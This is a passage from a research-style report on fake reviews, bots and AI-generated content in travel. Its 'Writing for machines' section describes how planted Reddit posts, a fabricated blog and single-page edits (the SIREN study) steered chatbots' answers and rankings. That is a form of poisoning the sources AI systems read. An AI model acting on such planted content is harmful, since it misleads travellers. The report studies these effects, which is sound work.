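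| Reviews on Tripadvisor, relative to Expedia | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Number per month | −18% |
| Average length | −4% (only weakly significant) |
| Average rating | +0.056 stars |
| Share that were strongly negative | −1.2 percentage points |

The number of reviews fell by about 22% at hotels below four stars and 12% at the rest. Strongly negative reviews also fell mainly at the lower-class hotels.

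Anything else that changed only on Tripadvisor could have affected these figures. For example, the company was cracking down on incentivised reviews in 2023, which could have reduced the number of reviews. But the average rating rose, and removing incentivised reviews should have lowered it because they are mostly positive.

The researchers first attributed the changes to two reactions. Some guests saw no need to write because the summary already covered their point, and others, mainly inexperienced reviewers, imitated its general and positive style. On this account, the higher ratings are partly misleading because unhappy guests are not posting. Even a few missing reviews could produce the increase. If a hotel has 100 reviews averaging 4.2 stars and two one-star reviewers decide not to post, the average rises by 0.065, more than the whole estimated effect.

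The same group, Cheng, Gao and colleagues, later reached a more favourable conclusion. In *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (2025), they argue that ratings rose because the summaries helped travellers choose hotels that suited them, so fewer had a bad stay. Ratings improved more at hotels travellers were more uncertain about, and the improvement came from guests' experiences of rooms, value, noise and service. This time they did not find reviewers imitating the summaries. They also report that the hotels' performance improved, which fewer reviews from unhappy guests would not explain.

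Both explanations could be partly right. Reviews alone can't separate them, because a guest who is satisfied with the summary and a guest who had nothing to complain about both leave no complaint. Many people who posted in the first weeks after the launch must have booked before it, so the summaries could not have guided their choice, which weakens the matching explanation. A survey of all guests, including those who don't post reviews, would be a better test.

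The summaries are probably a net benefit for ordinary questions, such as whether the rooms are noisy, because they are good at finding common complaints and let travellers compare more hotels in the same time. They do much worse on rare dangers, where the harm from a single omission can outweigh the benefit of many slightly better choices. Platforms could reduce this harm by showing reports of illness or harassment separately, however few there are. Many travellers would probably read these reports. Pasola cites a Safer Tourism Foundation finding that nearly two thirds of women prioritise safety when choosing accommodation.

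The fall in the number of reviews could also help people who post fakes, because a hotel that wants to inflate its score has no reason to stop posting them when a summary appears. If 3% of reviews are fake and the number of honest ones drops by 18% while the number of fakes stays the same, the fake share rises to 3.6%.

### Writing for machines

Some people now post recommendations mainly for software to find. In October 2024, Londoners on Reddit began to praise Angus Steakhouse, a chain that locals tend to avoid. Christian Calgie, a Daily Express reporter quoted by Gizmodo, described the posts as an attempt to get Google's AI to recommend the chain so that tourists and influencers would stay away from better restaurants. One post in CCM's *Fake Reviews to Fool AI* (2024) begins "As a local" and recommends the Piccadilly Circus branch to all tourists.

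The plan was plausible because Google was paying Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts. In *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*, Harding connects the episode to the search engine's reliance on Reddit. By then the praise had reached Google's ordinary search results but apparently not its AI Overviews, the generated answers above them. Reddit's moderators joined in the joke and, according to The Independent, left one of the posts up because it broke no rules.

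These posts are fake reviews under the definition used here because their writers hid their motive. Writing them did not require a bot or a language model, and the writers were not trying to help the restaurant.

Later tests show that one invented page can be enough to make a chatbot repeat false claims. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post with made-up claims about his talent for eating hot dogs. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as fact. The answers were easy to manipulate because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. Popular hotels are harder targets, since a chatbot can find thousands of other pages about them.

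A test with an invented deodorant brand supports this. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, ChatGPT put the brand first in its answers to all four narrow questions about skin irritation, but did not mention it when answering 13 more general questions. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it. By analogy, a fake page might influence the answer to "quiet guesthouse with parking near Lecce station" but not the answer to "best hotel in Rome".

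Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested two Claude models in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* and found that changes to a single web page put a chosen travel business first in 62 of 124 trials.

None of these tests placed fake guest reviews on a site such as Tripadvisor and measured whether chatbots' travel advice changed. The closest evidence comes from *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), which tested how twelve models chose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a large number of reviews raised it by 8.3. These effects are big, given that the average chance of selection among five hotels is 20%. Fake reviews that raise a hotel's displayed score would therefore probably lead chatbots to recommend it more often, even if the chatbots never process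 the text of any review.

Being first in the list was also worth about as much to a hotel as cutting its price by $12 a night, although position is not evidence of quality.

Chatbots can also give bad travel advice without any manipulation. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested three leading models on restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. The models overlooked real restaurants and recommended some that do not exist.

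## Bots and synthetic posts about destinations

Fake reviews usually concern a single business, but travellers also form opinions about whole places. A destination's image is the set of beliefs and impressions people hold about it as a place to visit, for example that Lisbon is sunny or that a certain island is too crowded in August. Part of that image comes from social media posts. Anyone can post about a place without having been there, and how many people see the post depends partly on how many accounts have already liked or shared it.

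### How bought likes reach real travellers

*Instagram Fake and Automated Account Detection* (2019) distinguishes automated accounts, which raise their own engagement figures, from fake accounts, which raise those of a paying customer. An automated account might follow people who post holiday photos and like their pictures to get them to follow back. A hotel might pay a seller of fake accounts to have them all like its video.

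Customers buy likes because feeds favour popular posts. According to *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022), platforms widely treat popularity as a sign of quality, which encourages people to inflate it and has created a market in likes, shares and followers. The paper cites research by De Cristofaro and colleagues on "like farms", which sell likes for Facebook pages and vary in how carefully they avoid detection.

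Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 people, and shows it to another 20,000 only if at least 50 accounts like it. If 3% of viewers like a video of a hotel's beach, it gets 30 likes and goes no further. With 20 bought likes it passes the test, and the next 20,000 viewers add 600 real likes. Only 20 of its 650 likes are now fake, about 3%, so anyone who inspects them will find that nearly all came from real people. If the platform also wants a 5% response from the second audience, the hotel has to buy 400 more. Bought likes are therefore cheapest at the start, when a few can decide whether a post spreads. (The thresholds are invented.)

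The effect of popularity also depends on the platform's design. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compared feeds that show the newest messages first with feeds that rank them by popularity, in settings modelled on four platforms. Among messages with at least one like, popularity ranking multiplied the number of likes by about 54 in the TikTok setting but had no detectable effect in the Facebook, Twitter and Reddit settings. Bought likes would probably be worth the most on a platform like TikTok.

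Recommended posts from pages that users did not follow rose from 8% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, according to *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024). Unlabelled AI images attracted high engagement in this period. One showed Jesus as a crab, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!", and received 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. The researchers suspect that Facebook's algorithm was partly responsible for this engagement, and many users did not seem to realise that the images were synthetic.

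Bots can also draw people into a discussion by commenting. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* examined CommentRobot, a bot on the Chinese platform Weibo, using more than 106,000 posts from January 2024 and an experiment with 348 users. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* reports that the bot's comments led to more engagement, often between human users in the discussion. The study was not about travel, and the bot was meant to encourage conversation. But if a new resort paid for the first few comments under a video of it, people would presumably join in the same way.

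### Half a million tweets about tourism and the pandemic

In *Tourism content on Twitter (X) during a crisis*, Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen (2024) looked for bots in posts about tourism. They collected 483,831 English-language tweets from 13 January 2020 to the end of 2021 that contained "tourism" and a pandemic term such as "covid" or "corona". They left out retweets, partly to limit the influence of bots.

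The researchers checked only some of the accounts. They read the posts of the 40 accounts that posted most and the 40 that received the most replies, and ran these accounts through Botometer, a machine-learning tool that scores an account from 0 to 5. A higher score means the account behaves more like the bots in the tool's training data. The researchers also scored the three leading accounts in each of eight clusters of hashtags, which an algorithm had grouped by how often the hashtags appeared together.

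The study therefore gives no figure for the share of tourism tweets that bots wrote. It does give the relative size of each cluster and the score of the account that used its hashtags most:

| Hashtag cluster | Share of hashtags | Leading account | Botometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism news | 77% | Tourism media | 4.2 |
| Hospitality news | 7% | NFT seller | 1.4 |
| Pacific destinations | 6% | Individual with bot features | 1.0 |
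| Fintech | 4% | NFT seller | 0.9 |
| South Asian destinations | 3% | Tourism business | 1.8 |
| Geek culture | 2% | Fintech business | 4.3 |
| UK pubs | Under 0.5% | Individual | 3.0 |
| "Love is not tourism" | Under 0.5% | Individual | 0.4 |

NFTs are digital tokens that people trade like collectibles. "Fintech" is financial technology, here mostly cryptocurrency. "Love is not tourism" was a campaign to reunite families separated by border closures.

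Nine of the 24 leading accounts scored 4 or higher on Botometer, and 11 scored below 2. But the scores are a poor guide to which accounts were harmful. The NFT sellers, which advertised under travel hashtags, got some of the lowest scores, while several tourism news feeds scored between 4 and 5. A feed that automatically posts every headline from a travel magazine is a bot under the definition used here, but it may be honest. Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen also sometimes disagreed with Botometer. They described the leading account in the Pacific cluster as having bot features, although it scored only 1.0.

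Botometer's known error rates are worse than these examples suggest. The researchers cite an estimate of 41% to 76% false positives and 71% to 90% false negatives. The first range probably means that 41% to 76% of the accounts the tool flags belong to people. If it were a false-positive rate in the usual sense, Botometer would flag a larger share of people than of bots. Either way, the tool misses most bots, so the researchers used it only alongside their own reading of the accounts.

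That reading produced the most convincing evidence. The most active account spent two years posting almost identical replies to other users, usually Indian media or well-known people. The replies were cryptic, full of emoticons, and kept repeating the words "trace", "test" and "corona". Botometer also gave this account a high score. Another very active account reposted many items and attached the names of places in Hawaii, Japan and the mainland United States to them. Only two of the 40 most active accounts were national tourism organisations, and another two were major NFT sellers.

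By contrast, half of the accounts that received the most replies belonged to politicians or other government representatives, and almost a quarter to traditional media. The government and media accounts all scored very low on Botometer. The bots posted constantly but evidently didn't become the centre of the conversation, although replies don't show how many people read the bots' posts.

### How much had nothing to do with tourism

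Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen conclude that a large amount of the content had little or nothing to do with tourism, and that automated accounts played a major part in distributing it. Their figures support a more modest conclusion, since the two clusters they consider off-topic, fintech and geek culture, together contained about 6% of hashtags. The share of tweets could differ, because some tweets have no hashtags and others have many. The clusters also include terms relevant to tourism. The most connected hashtags in the fintech cluster were #covid and #corona, and the geek-culture cluster included #zoom and #meetings, which were relevant to business travel in 2020.

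The hashtag counts contain a clear sign of spam. Among the 100 most common hashtags were #drone (911 uses), #coin (904), #mine (903), #kripto (903), #car (900), #electronic (898), #selfdriving (896) and #elonmusk (880). Eight unrelated words are unlikely to reach such similar totals by chance, so someone probably pasted the same block of hashtags into about 900 tweets. The obvious candidate is the NFT seller that led the fintech cluster. It used the cluster's hashtags 16,284 times, or about 18 times per tweet if it posted all 900 tweets.

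If so, fewer than 0.2% of the tweets were enough to make #elonmusk more common than #recovery (810) or #sustainable (795) in a collection about tourism during the pandemic. Even a tiny share of spam can distort a ranking of a dataset's most popular topics.

The tweets also predate ChatGPT. A bot using a current language model could vary its hashtags and leave no such pattern in the counts.

### Studies of brands and politics

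Larger studies of bots exist outside tourism. *A big data approach to examining social bots on Twitter* (Liu, 2019) analysed 29 million tweets about 24 brands in seven industries. It found that bots significantly distorted information about every brand and were significantly more effective than other accounts at spreading word of mouth. They did this mainly through the volume and emotional content of their posts. The abstract does not list the industries, so it is unclear whether they include hotels or airlines. One company usually manages a brand's image, whereas thousands of businesses, residents and visitors post about a destination such as Lisbon.

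*Disinformation Spillover* (2024), published in MIS Quarterly, examines a "ripple effect" of fake engagement by political bots on public attention. It doesn't cover travel, but bots that liked a few comments about pickpockets in Barcelona might similarly draw attention to street crime in general. The size of the effect could be very different, because people reading political comments aren't choosing a holiday destination.

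Bots can also increase engagement while making discussion less meaningful. *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows* (Roddel, 2025) describes research that found both effects, again outside travel. On a page about a hiking route, for example, bots might add comments that make it harder to find one from a walker who knows that a bridge is closed.

### What bots do to a tourist board's dashboard

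Tourist boards and researchers use social media to learn what people think of a destination. A typical dashboard counts the posts that mention a place, classifies each as positive or negative, and lists the most common topics. A paper by Arruda and António in *ENTER26 Working Paper Proceedings* (O'Connor, Rainoldi and Neidhardt, 2026) is about using what people post to detect signs of overtourism.

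Bots affect a dashboard even if no traveller ever sees their posts. Let *b* be the share of posts that come from bots, *h* the share of human posts that are positive and *a* the share of bot posts that are positive. The dashboard then shows

positive share = (1 − *b*)*h* + *ba*

and the error is *b*(*a* − *h*). Suppose 60% of human posts about an island are positive. If bots write 10% of all posts and praise the island every time, the dashboard shows 64%. If they only complain, it shows 54%. If 60% of the bots' posts are positive too, the sentiment score is correct, but the dashboard still overstates how many people are talking about the island.

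A steady error does less harm than a changing one. If a tourism board's image score is always four points too high, the board can still see whether its image is improving. But if bots start posting in the same month as a €200,000 advertising campaign, the board will see its score rise from 60% to 64% and may credit the campaign. The agency that ran the campaign would have little reason to check whether bots caused the rise.

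Filtering with a weak detector removes only some of the error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a tool correctly flags 20 of them but also flags 30 human accounts. These error rates are within the ranges reported for Botometer. Deleting the 50 flagged accounts leaves 80 bots among 950 accounts, so the bot share falls only from 10% to 8.4%. The deleted human accounts may also have something in common, such as regular posting, so the filter could introduce a new bias.

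Counting accounts instead of posts works better against a spammer who uses one account. If the 900 tweets with identical hashtags all came from one account, they would count once. This doesn't help against someone who controls 900 accounts. Analysts can also compare spikes with events, as Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen did when they matched the peaks of March and April 2020 to the declaration of the pandemic and the first lockdowns. A spike that matches no event deserves a closer look. Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen recommend that researchers consider how partial and unreliable Twitter data can be before they start, and that they read a sample of the posts as well as count them.

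Dashboards can also give a false picture of who is posting. Only three of the 40 most active accounts in the tourism study appeared to belong to women, and two of those three seemed to be automated or fake. A tourism board that used the most active accounts to learn what female travellers want would have had only one apparently genuine account to draw on.

Axios' *Bots fuel "viral" posts on social media, distorting public sentiment* (2024) reports an analysis by the public relations firm Jackson Spalding of posts attacking American companies over their diversity policies. The firm said bots generated much of the volume around these posts, mainly by reposting and liking them. If travel bots behave the same way, a dataset of original tweets and replies, without retweets, would miss most of their activity. Jackson Spalding has an interest in the finding because it sells advice to companies that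 face such attacks, but tourist boards face a similar risk. A board that sees thousands of reposts of a complaint about cruise ships may change its policy without knowing how many residents or visitors agree.

### Three attractions that did not exist

False posts can also send travellers to attractions that do not exist. In 2025, an elderly Malaysian couple travelled more than 300 km from Kuala Lumpur to Perak to ride a cable car that existed only in an AI-generated video. An account called TV Rakyat had published the video on TikTok, and the video's creator reportedly used Google's Veo 3 generator, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

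Jasmine (2025) describes the video in *Elderly duo travel across Malaysia for cable car ride seen in clip*. For nearly three minutes, a reporter introduces the "Kuak SkyRide", visitors queue at a ticket counter, and cabins pass over trees and grazing deer. Near the end, an old woman in the background does a handstand and briefly turns into a shapeless blob. The couple either missed this or didn't find it suspicious. When a hotel worker told them the video was fake, the wife asked why anyone would want to lie, since there was even a reporter in it. She wanted to sue the reporter.

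The story of the couple depends mainly on the worker's post on the social media platform Threads, and details have changed in later versions. In Which? Travel's account, the couple were on holiday in Thailand. The Star's *Is a video of a cable car connecting Perak and Kedah real?* (2025) quotes the district officer confirming that the cable car did not exist and calling the video "quite exciting to see". The police had received no reports of losses or fraud, and the video later disappeared from social media. The known harm was therefore the couple's journey and embarrassment, with no measured harm to businesses in Perak.

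In July 2025, the website of a real travel company, Tasmania Tours, published an AI-generated article on Tasmania's best hot springs. The article mistakenly recommended the non-existent Weldborough Hot Springs as a "peaceful escape" in the forest, listing it alongside a real thermal pool in the south of the island. Weldborough is a former tin-mining village with a cold river. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that the same list included a place known as the coldest in Australia.

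The site's owner, Scott Hennessey, had outsourced his marketing to a firm that used AI. He said he normally checked each article, but this one had gone online while he was abroad. He said he used the service because a small company has to keep its content new to compete with "the big boys". Nothing suggests that he meant to deceive anyone, and there is no mention of bots or bought likes in the reports.

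Kristy Probert, who owns the pub in the very remote village of Weldborough, began to get calls about the springs in September. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports her estimate that these rose to about five a day, with at least two or three people turning up to look for the springs. If she meant two or three a day, that is 60 to 90 people a month. One group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour.

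She mainly lost time on the phone, and may have sold some of the visitors a drink. The travel company suffered more, telling CNN that the online hate and damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying". The mistake could also have been dangerous. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University, told CNN that she had seen AI give very inaccurate advice about the length and difficulty of Tasmanian walks, some of which have no phone signal.

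In the third case, an image on Instagram showed a Christmas market outside Buckingham Palace, supposedly the palace's first. In *The rise of fake days out on social media*, Leach describes a royal enthusiast named Vathoulla who bought expensive train tickets to London with her sister and found no market. A shop assistant at the Royal Mews told her she was not the first to ask about it, and as she left she heard another visitor ask the same thing.

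Nobody knows who made the image. Several accounts posted it, including london.travelers, which has 2.5 million followers. That account later deleted the post and did not respond to Which?. Leach notes that influencers with more than a million followers can earn up to £18,000 per post, so an account of that size has a financial reason to share whatever attracts attention, although there is no evidence of what it earned from this post. Even comments warning that a post is fake count as engagement and can help it spread.

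These cases show that synthetic material can lead people to travel, including at least dozens to Tasmania if Probert's account is right. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because travellers who feel foolish may not tell anyone. The Malaysian couple were too embarrassed to check with their children before the trip.

Inventing an attraction doesn't require AI. *What's behind the rise of the fake tourist attraction?* (Marcus, 2026) describes a supposedly historic Greek site with sculpted columns, a lake and a handful of five-star Tripadvisor reviews. *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions* (Corry, 2026) reports that a mock Greek amphitheatre in Italy, apparently the same place, charged $46 for entry. Someone had to build that site, whereas a video of an invented cable car costs far less and can be made from abroad.

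### Does an AI label put visitors off?

People might be less keen to visit a destination if they knew that a post about it was AI-generated. In *The Impact of Generative AI Content Disclosure on Consumer Engagement*, Bachwani (2024) tested this with 133 American Instagram users who liked to travel. All saw content about an invented destination called Shermer. Bachwani told 67 that AI had generated it and 66 that humans had.

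On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to visit was 2.92 in the AI group and 4.01 in the human group. This is a large difference, a little less than one standard deviation. The AI group also rated the information as less accurate, reliable and trustworthy (3.88 compared with 4.56). Bachwani attributes about a quarter of the difference in intention (0.26 points) to this lower rating. The rest must have other causes, such as a dislike of AI or a feeling that the pictures did not show a real place.

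Bachwani calls the second condition "non-disclosure", but participants in it were told that humans had made the content, which may have reassured them. The experiment therefore measures the difference between an AI label and a human label. Adding an AI label to an ordinary post, which usually has no label, could have a smaller effect.

The participants also spent only about two minutes on the survey, and Shermer is fictional. Someone who reads an AI-labelled post about Rome already knows that Rome exists and can look at other pictures of it. A label might help more for an unfamiliar place, since the reader has less reason to assume it is real. The woman in Malaysia said she had seen no comments under the video indicating that it was fake.

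Bachwani also compared engagement on 501 AI-generated Instagram posts and 500 made by people. The human posts averaged 43,963 likes, comments and shares, and the AI posts averaged 9,456. But all the AI posts came from one page and all the human posts from another, so the gap could reflect how many followers each page had. The comparison is therefore not evidence that people prefer human-made travel pictures. The engagement with crab Jesus suggests that many people will react to an AI image when they aren't told it is one.

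### Effects on arrivals and bookings

None of these studies measures whether coordinated false posts changed how many people visited a destination or booked a room there. Garay-Tamajón and Roelofsen counted tweets, Liu studied how word of mouth spread, and Bachwani asked about intentions. The closest thing to a count of arrivals is a publican's estimate of how many people came looking for hot springs, but a single careless article caused those visits, not coordinated posts.

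False posts could plausibly affect how many people visit a destination, since online ratings influenced which restaurants tourists chose in Rome. But a city's arrivals also depend on flights, prices, weather and news. If monthly arrivals normally vary by 5% for such reasons, a campaign that deterred 1% of visitors would be very hard to detect. False or exaggerated posts may also follow real trouble, such as a strike or a crime wave, that itself leads people to cancel holidays. In a simple comparison, all the cancellations would then appear to result from the posts.

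A small place would be easier to study. A researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare overnight stays in Weldborough with those in similar Tasmanian villages before and after July 2025. To study a coordinated campaign, the researcher would also need to know when it began, which places it targeted and how many real people saw it. Platforms are best placed to know this, and they could match the dates of campaigns they have removed to booking records from hotels or travel agencies.

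## How suspicion of AI changes readers' trust

In Bachwani's experiment, people were less keen to visit a fictional destination when they thought AI had written about it. Travel reviews seldom carry an AI label, so readers have to guess who wrote them, and they guess badly. A traveller who suspects, even wrongly, that a chatbot wrote a review may ignore it, decide that the hotel is dishonest, or stop using the site. Most experiments measure only the first reaction.

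### Fewer "useful" votes on Yelp

In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) collected the Yelp reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants from January 2022 to August 2023. They ran ZeroGPT, an online AI-text detector, on the 79,233 reviews that were long enough and compared the "useful" votes that flagged and unflagged reviews received. They did the same with "helpful" votes on 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products.

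Before ChatGPT's release, flagged Yelp reviews received about as many useful votes as other reviews. Afterward, they received fewer, by 16.6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the vote counts vary). This estimate accounts for differences in length, star rating, tone, price and type of restaurant. On Amazon, the gap after the release was 14.2% of a standard deviation.

The average Yelp review had 1.33 useful votes, with a standard deviation of 5.51, so the gap is about 0.9 votes. That seems too large to come only from readers who recognised ChatGPT's writing. ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of reviews before ChatGPT existed and about 2.3% in July 2023. If its false-positive rate stayed the same, people wrote roughly two thirds of the reviews it flagged that month. If those human reviews lost no votes, each ChatGPT review would have had to lose about 2.6, twice as many as an average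 review gets. Either readers also passed over human reviews that resembled ChatGPT's, or something else lowered the count, possibly the age of the reviews. Newer reviews have had less time to collect votes, and this comparison does not adjust for that.

A second analysis adjusts for lasting differences between good and bad reviewers by following nearly 5,000 people who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. When a reviewer's detected AI use rose by one standard deviation, useful votes fell by 6.5% of a standard deviation (not 6.5% of the votes). However, reviewers who turned to ChatGPT may also have begun to put in less effort, which the method doesn't adjust for. On Amazon, where fewer than 1,300 reviewers qualified, the fall was 3.3% of a standard deviation and could be due to chance.

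In the same analysis, only reviewers outside Yelp's Elite programme lost votes. Knight and colleagues suggest that the Elite badge reassures readers, and recommend such badges to other platforms. But in the simple comparison, the gap was larger for Elite reviews (20.3%) than for others (9.1%). The badge also rewards active, well-regarded reviewers and does not prove that they ate at the restaurants they reviewed.

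In April 2023, during the study, Yelp added prompts to its review form that reminded people to cover food, service and ambiance, and ticked off each topic as they wrote. In *AI in the Pen*, Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) estimate from restaurant reviews in seven American cities that the prompts made reviews 4.8% longer and reduced helpfulness votes by 3.7%. They attribute the lost votes to text that was harder to read, not to suspicion. Everyone saw the prompts by default, so the prompts can't easily explain why flagged reviews did worse than unflagged ones. But their effect does show that reviews can lose votes for reasons unrelated to who readers think wrote them.

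San Francisco is also an unusual place to measure suspicion. Knight and colleagues chose it because its residents were likely to try ChatGPT early, but those residents may also have been quick to notice its style. The data end nine months after ChatGPT's release. Readers have since seen far more AI text, which could have made them more suspicious or more tolerant.

### What readers were told mattered more than who wrote the text

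The Yelp data can't show whether readers dislike AI writing itself or any review that seems to be written by AI. Knight and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, publishing their plans beforehand. In the first, 292 people each rated two Yelp reviews from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Half read reviews by real customers, and half read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten. The researchers told some readers in each group that the customer had written the text and others that ChatGPT had.

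| Real author | Author named to readers | Authenticity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer | Baseline | Baseline |
| ChatGPT | Customer | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | −1.77 | −0.64 |
| Customer | ChatGPT | −2.53 | −1.54 |

When readers believed that a customer had written the text, ChatGPT's versions did about as well as the originals. Labeling the text as ChatGPT's lowered the ratings of both, and the drop was larger for the customers' own words. The reason isn't clear, though a chatty personal story may seem especially false when readers think a machine made it up.

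The ChatGPT versions were rewrites of real reviews and kept much of their content. The experiment is therefore good evidence about guests who polish a true account, but it provides little evidence about the quality of invented reviews. The label was also more explicit than anything a traveller sees, and telling readers that ChatGPT wrote a restaurant review could easily make them think that nobody ate there.

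### How much a "verified" label helps

The second experiment tested that idea directly. All 587 participants read reviews that ZeroGPT had classed as human-written. The researchers attributed the reviews to the customer, to ChatGPT, or to the customer with ChatGPT as editor. They also told half of the participants that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience".

The main results exclude readers in the verified groups who did not believe that the reviewer had been there. Knight and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, and it removed 86 of 1,174 ratings. But it makes the verified label look more effective, because it compares only believers in the verified groups with everyone in the unverified groups. The appendix adds the excluded readers back, and the table shows both versions, relative to an unverified review that readers thought a customer had written.

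| Author named to readers | Quality rated | Unverified | Verified, without doubters | Verified, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Authenticity | −1.35 | −0.30 | −0.78 |
| ChatGPT | Usefulness | −0.76 | +0.09 | −0.25 |
| Customer, edited by ChatGPT | Authenticity | −0.71 | −0.26 | −0.60 |
| Customer, edited by ChatGPT | Usefulness | −0.62 | −0.13 | −0.42 |

Verification removes most of the penalty when the doubters are excluded. When they are included, it removes about two thirds of the loss in usefulness for a review supposedly written by ChatGPT, but only a third for one supposedly edited by it. So readers' suspicion that the visit was invented explains much of the penalty, but some readers also seem to dislike AI help even when the customer is real. An honest guest who uses AI to polish her review would therefore gain less from a "verified stay" badge than the main result suggests.

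Readers have some reason to prefer verified reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models drove the effect, not price cuts. Lerman and colleagues think some firms were using AI to attack rivals. But angry customers using a better chatbot to draft complaints could produce the same pattern, and the data do not identify which reviews used AI.

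### When nobody names the author

In the third experiment, 286 people read Yelp reviews with no information about the author. ZeroGPT had flagged half of the 50 reviews as AI-generated. Readers rated the flagged reviews 0.18 points lower on authenticity, but the difference in usefulness, the quality that Yelp users vote on, could have been due to chance.

The penalty was much larger when a reader judged a flagged review to be mostly AI-written, at 0.89 points on authenticity and 0.31 on usefulness. But participants made this judgement after rating the review, so some may have called it AI-written because they disliked it. Amazon customers sometimes do this with books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestsellers and found accusations of AI authorship in every category, including gardening. For a few books, several readers cited specific evidence,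 such as an author who did not exist. For the others, readers mainly used "AI-generated" to call the writing shallow or formulaic.

ZeroGPT's flags also matched readers' suspicions poorly. People were only 6.8 percentage points more likely to judge a review mostly AI-written if ZeroGPT had flagged it. Knight and colleagues argue that the Yelp results therefore understate the effect, and that a reader who was certain of AI use might rate usefulness one standard deviation lower. That calculation assumes suspicion accounts for all of the lost votes, which the Yelp data cannot establish.

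Other experiments without labels suggest that AI reviews persuade readers as well as human reviews do, or nearly as well, when readers have no particular reason to suspect them. In a 2025 experiment on dining out, 302 people saw a restaurant with a four-star rating and then read five-star reviews of it. One group read reviews by people, another read polished AI fabrications, and a third read AI fabrications with human-like mistakes. All three kinds increased people's intention to visit, and the groups did not differ significantly in that intention or in how fake they found the reviews. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

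Comparing reviews directly may help readers a little in spotting AI ones. In *AI vs. Human Travel Reviews*, a small student project, 76 people saw a real travel review beside an AI one and picked the more human-like. They favoured the real review in four of five pairs. Tripadvisor readers don't have this help, because nobody tells them that one of two reviews must be artificial.

Readers who believe AI wrote a review rate it lower, while those who are told nothing mostly respond to its content, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

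### How a general warning affects honest writers

Travellers often know that some reviews are written by machines, but not which ones. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) recreated this situation with Airbnb hosts. Participants read short profiles and rated the hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100. People had written every profile, regardless of what participants were told about who wrote them.

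In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written all the profiles, and another believed AI had. Both groups' ratings averaged 66.6. In the third experiment, 208 people rated profiles that earlier volunteers had judged to be either human-written or machine-written. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the published estimates.

| What participants were told or asked | Human-looking profiles | Machine-looking profiles |
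|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all of them | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, with the machine-looking ones labelled as AI | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and participants judged each profile's authorship first | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Participants trusted the machine-looking profiles slightly more than the others, but trusted them less once they heard that AI had written some of the profiles, although the profiles themselves had not changed. On a 100-point scale, the gap shifted by 3.1 points without labels and by 5.0 points when participants had to judge authorship first. These shifts are modest, and the researchers did not measure bookings.

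The general warning did not make people distrust hosts overall. Average trust across both kinds of profile stayed at 70 or 71, and fell to about 68 only when participants had to judge authorship. Travel advice can also encourage the habit of judging authorship. Elliott tells travellers to "trust no one" where AI is concerned.

The hosts who lost trust had done nothing wrong. Participants took informal language and personal details as signs of a human, and lists of facts as signs of AI. Such impressions are widely shared but unreliable. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people relied on misleading cues and could not spot AI-written self-descriptions. Many readers could therefore wrongly suspect AI when a guest writes "Clean room. Good breakfast. Near the station."

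### Why suspicion makes honest praise less useful

Suspicion also hurts the reader, because she learns less from each honest review. Suppose a traveller gives an unfamiliar guesthouse an even chance of being good. Honest guests praise a good guesthouse 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, while fake reviews always praise. If she believes that a share *π* of reviews are fake, one glowing review multiplies her odds that the guesthouse is good by

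[*π* + 0.9(1 − *π*)] / [*π* + 0.3(1 − *π*)]

Suppose, using invented rates, that a traveler thinks a hotel has a 50% chance of being good, then reads a positive review. If she thinks 3% of reviews are fake, the review raises her estimate to 74%. If she thinks half are fake, it raises her estimate to only 59%, even if the review is honest. A hotel with hundreds of reviews can make up for this lost trust more easily than a new guesthouse with five.

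In this example, fake reviews are always positive, so a bad review must be honest, and it lowers the chance to 12.5% however many fakes the traveller suspects. Widespread suspicion of fake praise could therefore make a rival's false one-star review more effective, as the results of Meng and colleagues also suggested. A traveller who distrusts every review equally may instead dismiss a true report of food poisoning.

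### From the review to the hotel

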